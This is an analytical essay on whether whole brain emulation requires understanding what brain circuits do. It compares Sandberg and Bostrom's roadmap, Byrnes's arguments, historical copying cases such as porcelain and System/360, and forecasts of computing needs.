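Nobody has to know what any circuit is for. Hanson cites as evidence artificial ears and eyes, which already work. He also notes that most brain signals seem to be spikes, which are easy to distinguish from everything else in the tissue.

Sandberg and Bostrom call the condition in the second step scale separation. A physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom, because the large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the small-scale details. In a turbulent fluid the large-scale behaviour does depend on those details, so predicting it means following them too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain is like the fluid at every scale.

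*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels at which a brain could be modeled, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. The consensus at a 2007 workshop in Oxford was that an emulation would have to work between level 4, a network of spiking neurons, and level 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside and around the cells. Two participants thought an early emulation might need level 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. Levels further down the list require more computing power but usually less understanding, since the physics of a membrane is better known than what a brain region does.

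The artificial ears and eyes are weaker evidence than they seem. Their designers knew that an ear turns sound into nerve signals, and built a different device that does the same job. That is a success for reverse engineering, but it doesn't show that somebody could copy a circuit in the middle of the brain without knowing what it does.

The second step is also too strong. A brain has to keep working through fevers, injuries and old age, so natural selection should weed out mechanisms that depend on conditions that are easily disrupted. But selection would not remove an odd mechanism that works reliably, even if it carries signals by a route no modeller would think to include.

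### Simple functions, tangled mechanisms

Byrnes expects evolved machinery to be full of such routes. One of his examples in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is Thompson's evolved circuit of 37 logic gates, whose parts affected one another through electromagnetic fields or the power supply as well as through their intended connections. Thompson's paper didn't try to explain how the circuit worked. Byrnes thinks a good physicist with enough data could roughly work it out, but that this would be much harder with 370 components and limited measurements. Neurons have even more physical properties for evolution to exploit. For example, a dendrite, one of the branches where a neuron usually receives signals, also acts as a spring when something pulls on it.

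His main biological example, the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, shows how hard this can be. The same identified neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and it can change its composition over time. Byrnes takes this account from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and says he hasn't checked its references. Sandberg and Bostrom list the same ganglion among the few small networks for which researchers had built models that weren't far simpler than the real networks. Both descriptions can be true, since a model can include nearly every known detail of a circuit without explaining how the circuit produces its rhythm.

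Byrnes argues that a circuit's tangled details don't matter to someone who only wants the rhythm it produces. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a circuit is useful, it should be possible to understand what it does and why that helps. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to understand than those of a worm with 100 neurons, because any detail of the worm might be a side effect of something else or an adaptation to a situation that arises once every five generations. With human intelligence, researchers know which abilities they are trying to explain, such as holding a conversation or inventing new technology.

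That comparison sets the whole design of a worm against some of what people can do. If we compare single behaviours, the worm is surely easier, since crawling towards food is simpler than conversation. But Byrnes's comparison is the right one for someone who wants a capable machine and doesn't need it to reproduce the rest of a person.

A bigger problem with the argument is that knowing what a circuit does is not always enough to write code that does the same thing. It is enough for a circuit that produces a rhythm. But for decades people knew exactly what a program for labelling photographs should do, and nobody could write a good one by hand. They succeeded by training neural networks, whose weights are hard to interpret.

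Byrnes's later post makes a more careful version of the argument, which partly closes the gap. He imagines the program for a reverse-engineered mind as an unusually complicated machine learning project. People could read the learning algorithms, which would have variables with sensible names such as "value function", but the trained parts would still be "giant illegible databases of numbers". Today's language models also have a readable training program and unreadable weights. Their success supports Byrnes's claim that people can get useful functions without first untangling the brain, although most of the models' knowledge is in the unreadable weights.

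He also argues that the brain's basic design can't be too long. Humans have only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and these have to build the rest of the body as well. He concludes that the brain has at most hundreds or a few thousand distinct functional parts. The count is rough, because cells can use the same genes in many combinations. A firmer limit comes from the whole genome, whose three billion letters hold about six billion bits. Shared among $10^{14}$ synapses, that comes to 0.00006 bits each, so the genome can't list a brain's connections one by one and has to encode general rules for growth and learning instead. This helps someone who wants to build a humanlike mind more than someone who wants to copy a particular person, because much of what makes a person different from others is in connections that the genome doesn't specify.

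### Two puzzles that people have since solved

Byrnes used two examples from mathematics to show that simple things can behave in ways nobody understands. When he wrote, both were open problems.

The first was the fifth Busy Beaver number. The Busy Beaver game covers every Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, that has $n$ states and starts on a tape filled with zeros. Among the machines that eventually stop, $\Sigma(n)$ is the largest number of ones that any leaves on the tape, and $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any takes. Finding these numbers requires settling whether each machine ever stops. In 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the values for five states.

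An online collaboration released the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value in the spring of 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) report in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that $\Sigma(5)$ is 4,098 and $S(5)$ is 47,176,870. Their program proved whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and the proof assistant Coq checked the reasoning.

Most proofs that a machine never stops work by finding a set of situations that the machine can't leave. Take a machine that writes a one and moves right whenever it reads a zero. It always has only ones behind it and only zeros ahead. Each step leads to another situation of the same kind, and the machine doesn't stop in any of them, so we can know that it runs for ever without simulating every step.

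The general methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed their own proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps. Running it that long at a billion steps a second would take about $10^{35}$ years, yet people proved what it eventually does. Another needed almost 7,000 lines of formal proof, although a five-state machine has only ten instructions. People did come to understand the machines that Byrnes called inscrutable, but his broader point holds up well here, because ten instructions that take a minute to write down took years to understand.

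The puzzle is also still unsolved for six states. Blanchard and colleagues describe six-state machines that may or may not ever halt, and finding out seems to depend on hard mathematics. Byrnes noted that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the question for 1,919 states, and perhaps for far fewer. Researchers have since reduced that figure to 748, and smaller figures are awaiting verification.

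His second example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Calculations had always agreed with it, but nobody could say why it was true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's AI model Claude, written in 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independent programs had checked it.

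The hypothesis is therefore settled, but Byrnes asked why it holds. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks don't explain the proof, and reports Aaronson's view that extracting its ideas will take years. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, it reached more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

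Byrnes had assumed that the Riemann hypothesis has an explanation, so the proof doesn't contradict him. The two cases do show that a long failure to explain something is weak evidence that people never will. They are less informative about brains, because a Turing machine's ten instructions are fully known from the start, whereas much of the difficulty with the lobster's ganglion is finding out what its parts are doing.

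### Emulation without understanding

Byrnes's second claim is that people won't be able to emulate a brain from its parts unless they know what the parts are for. He would prefer to be wrong, because he thinks a copy that nobody could modify would be safer than a design that anyone could enlarge or give new motives. He and the people he disagrees with both want to start with a human connectome, which he expects to be the slow and expensive part, but they differ over what has to happen next.

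His first example is the release of breast milk. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes, sending a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which releases the milk. Someone who knows this can write it into a program in a sentence. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others took decades to work out how the cells produce the pulses. No synapses or electrical junctions linked the cells, so researchers couldn't see how they synchronised. In Leng's 2008 model, the cells synchronise by releasing oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites into the surrounding tissue, so even a perfect map of the synapses would have left out these signals.

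A second example is an animal's aversion to a food that made it sick hours later. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism. A new taste starts two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex after 15 to 30 minutes. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who sent signals to such a neuron and recorded its response for a few seconds would see it react differently on different days for no visible reason.

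Testing how a neuron's longer history affects its response would be slow. If the response depends on whether a relevant event happened in each of the last eight hours, there are 256 possible histories, and trying each of them once would take 85 days. Checking one suspected cause, such as a new taste five hours earlier, would take far less time, but researchers would first have to suspect that cause.

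Byrnes uses his third example to question how much work emulation would save. He suspects that a brain has as many kinds of part as kinds of circuit, in which case copying it part by part would save no work. Copying would save work if, as people may suppose, a few kinds of part were arranged into a great many different circuits, because describing the parts would then be much easier than understanding the circuits. As evidence that the parts vary, some synapses in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal from a dendrite. Many receptors also do more than let charged particles into a cell. They set off chains of reactions that can change which genes the cell uses, or how its synapses learn, over almost any length of time.

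These examples share a debugging problem. If a simulated brain doesn't behave properly, its makers know that something is missing, but not what. If they knew that a circuit was supposed to release a hormone every few minutes, they could test that circuit separately instead of searching the whole brain.

One reply is that researchers can find errors without knowing what anything is for, by recording from real neurons, comparing each one with its simulated counterpart, and correcting whatever doesn't match. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's experiments with artificial networks suggest that recording a small sample of the neurons might be enough. The oxytocin cells show the limits of this approach. Recordings of their spikes would show that the simulated cells weren't bursting together, but not that the real cells were signalling through their dendrites. The modellers would have to think of adding a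 new kind of signal, and copying was supposed to make that sort of insight unnecessary.

Simulations give Byrnes's claim mixed support. Shiu and colleagues' model of a fly's brain worked well for feeding and grooming although it left out nearly everything on his list, so his examples don't show that every circuit needs such details. But nobody has reproduced a worm's full behaviour from its parts. His examples show at most that some circuits depend on mechanisms people would miss, not how common those circuits are, because he chose them for being strange.

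Sandberg and Bostrom accept that choosing what to copy and testing a simulation both take some understanding, but they expect the amount needed to fall far short of a full explanation of the mind. So the dispute is over how often a modeller will need to know what a circuit does, and this could well differ between the cortex and the hypothalamus.

### Porcelain, mainframes and microprocessors

*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, compares two cases in which people tried to copy something they didn't understand. One is porcelain, which Chinese potters had developed into its best-known form by the fourteenth century. Europeans bought enormous quantities and tried to imitate it with glass, soapstone and animal bones. Florence produced a softer kind in about 1575, but Johann Böttger, an alchemist in Saxony, made the first true European porcelain in 1708, roughly four centuries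 after the Chinese had perfected it.

The other case is IBM's System/360, a family of large computers that went on sale in 1965. In 1967 the Soviet Union invited its allies to help clone it, and they had their first working machine by 1971. The clones could run IBM's programs with relatively little difficulty, although their internal designs were often quite different. One East German model combined features that no single IBM machine had together. By 1965 the American company RCA was already advertising computers that shared most of System/360's instructions but had their own internal design.

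Guest and colleagues attribute the difference to what counted as success. Porcelain has to match the original's material properties, and very few recipes achieve that, whereas many designs work for a cloned computer because it only has to run the same programs. The computer's standard, called functional equivalence, lets engineers use whatever parts are available.

Both groups of imitators also had inside help. The clone's engineers had IBM's documents, some obtained legally and some through spies. These gave them the complete list of instructions that any program could use, so they knew what their machine had to do. Europeans also sent spies to learn how porcelain was made, and a French missionary, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, described the Chinese method in detail. But his letters date from 1712 and 1722, after Böttger had succeeded, so Saxony didn't rely on them.

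Two cases can't establish a general rule, particularly when the later one had two more centuries of science behind it. Both are also cases of copying, so they don't directly show whether copying is easier than inventing, though porcelain allows a rough comparison. Chinese potters were making a primitive form before the Tang dynasty ended in 907, and the form that Europeans admired dates from 1279 at the earliest, so the improvement took at least 370 years. Porcelain began to reach Europe in larger quantities at the start of the sixteenth century, so Europeans took about two hundred years to copy it. They didn't have the recipe, but they knew that such a material could exist and could handle pieces of it.

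Other evidence suggests that building from scratch is easier. Guest and colleagues quote the engineer Michael Rekoff, who wrote about reverse engineering in 1985. He thought anyone could reproduce a knife from its dimensions, its materials and how its maker had treated them, but that with a microprocessor it was probably "easier to start with a clean sheet of paper". David Wellman added in 1989 that reverse engineering was getting harder as circuits shrank, at least for people who didn't know what the designers had intended.

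Engineers have since shown that Rekoff's advice doesn't hold for every chip. The Visual6502 team managed to copy the processor that Jonas and Kording studied because it has only a few thousand transistors and engineers already understood how they work. A modern chip has billions. Whether copying is easier than redesigning therefore depends on the chip's size, how well people understand its parts, and whether the new version has to match the original exactly. If it doesn't, Rekoff's advice to start from a clean sheet looks much more attractive.

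### Copying something that nobody designed

Guest and colleagues don't think any of this history applies to minds. IBM's engineers had intentions, wrote specifications and divided their machines into modules, and the people who copied the machines could use all of this. Nobody engineered the mind, so it has no specification to copy. Some scientists treat evolution as a kind of designer, but Guest and colleagues see no sensible way to find out what such a designer intended.

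They also accuse cognitive scientists of mixing two incompatible methods. Someone who regards the mind as a computer should care about its function and expect that many different mechanisms could produce it. But researchers often judge a model by how closely its activity matches brain recordings, a test better suited to things defined by their material, such as porcelain. Two identical laptops can show different things on their screens, while a laptop and a single-board computer can play the same film. So we can't necessarily judge whether two machines can do the same things by how closely their activity correlates.

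This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a correlation as proof that a model has found the brain's algorithm. But the two methods are compatible. The Visual6502 team copied a chip's structure, as if it were a substance, and got a machine that runs the same games. Copying one of the laptops part by part, including its memory contents, would produce the same picture on the screen. Brain emulation likewise aims to match the structure closely enough for the function to follow, and comparing the copy's activity with the original's is a sensible way to look for mistakes.

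People can also recover an algorithm that nobody designed. Zhong and colleagues worked out a great deal about how their networks add numbers, although the networks learned the steps during training. Similarly, biologists can work out what a heart valve is for without knowing anyone's intentions, by seeing what happens to the blood when the valve fails.

The missing specification is harder to overcome. The people who cloned System/360 could check their machine against a finite list of instructions, and a machine that carried out all of them correctly was finished. No such list exists for a person. Guest and colleagues add that when a cloned computer fails to run a program, the engineers can't necessarily work out from the failure what to fix. Byrnes makes the same complaint about brain simulations, but he wants researchers to work out the specification, while Guest and colleagues reject reverse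 engineering altogether as a way to study minds.

### Forecasts of which route would come first

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when people would be able to afford enough computing power to run a human brain in real time. They assumed that prices would keep falling as they had until 2008, and gave two dates for each level of detail, one based on ordinary computers and one on supercomputers. The last column shows how long each emulation could run on $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations, the number Meta reported in 2024 for training the largest version of its language model Llama 3.1.

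| What the emulation tracks | Operations per second | Year when $1 million would be enough | Running time for one Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons (level 4) | $10^{18}$ | 2019 to 2042 | 14 months |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron (level 5) | $10^{22}$ | 2033 to 2068 | 1 hour |
| Chemical concentrations (level 6) | $10^{25}$ | 2044 to 2087 | 4 seconds |
| Proteins (level 7) | $10^{26}$ | 2048 to 2093 | 0.4 seconds |

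*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) concludes that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating the electrophysiology of neurons (level 5 on its scale) is detailed enough, and that emulation of simple mammals could come one or two decades earlier. These dates are for when computers will be powerful enough, assuming that somebody has scanned the brain and knows how to turn the scan into a model.

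For a project with a billion dollars, the estimated dates are 11 to 19 years earlier. On these estimates, it could have afforded the computing for level 4 by 2023. The table also indicates that computing power isn't the main obstacle at that level, since a company has already used more computing on a single language model than a level 4 emulation would need for a year. If a brain needs level 6, the same amount of computing would produce four seconds of thought. So nobody can say how much computing one route needs compared with the other until they know how much detail matters.

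Small animals provide a cleaner test. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that existing computers could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies in some detail. Eighteen years later, no one has completely emulated any of these animals, or even the much smaller roundworm. Researchers have lacked data and understanding rather than computing power.

In 2014 Sandberg tried to allow for those as well. In Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements does:

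$$T=\max(T_{\text{hardware}},\,T_{\text{scanning}},\,T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Sandberg drew each date at random from a range he considered plausible, and repeated this 100,000 times. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives it a 50% chance of arriving before 2064 and a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% and hardware in 32%. The ranking of the obstacles therefore depends heavily on the price data, and Sandberg says the results largely reflect his own guesses. Nothing that has happened since contradicts his dates, because he gave almost no chance to an emulation before 2030.

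People disagreed more about which route would produce a machine with human abilities first. Hanson's book describes a world in which emulations do. Byrnes expected people to build human-level AI first, and events so far fit his prediction. By late 2026, systems built from scratch could hold conversations and write software, and one had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a new proof counts as an invention, these systems have both of the abilities Byrnes named as the target.

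But Byrnes expected researchers to work out the learning algorithms of the neocortex and rewrite them, and in the comments on his later post he said he didn't expect large language models to reach human-level intelligence. The systems that got furthest owe little to the details of the neocortex. Their developers trained a general design on a vast amount of human writing, without first finding out how people produce it.

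AI arrived before brain emulation, which is good evidence about what was practical but doesn't isolate how hard each problem is. Very few people work directly on brain emulation, and AI companies have had vastly more money. Some of that difference comes from the technologies themselves. A moderately good language model can already earn money to fund a better one, while a map of half a brain is useful to neuroscientists but can't do tasks such as answering letters.

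Sandberg's model also suggests that a long period without visible progress wouldn't rule out emulation. If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, the scanners and computers will already be ready, and one discovery about how to infer a brain's function from its structure could suddenly produce a working copy. Byrnes expects people to build human-level AI first and then use it to work out how to upload a mind.
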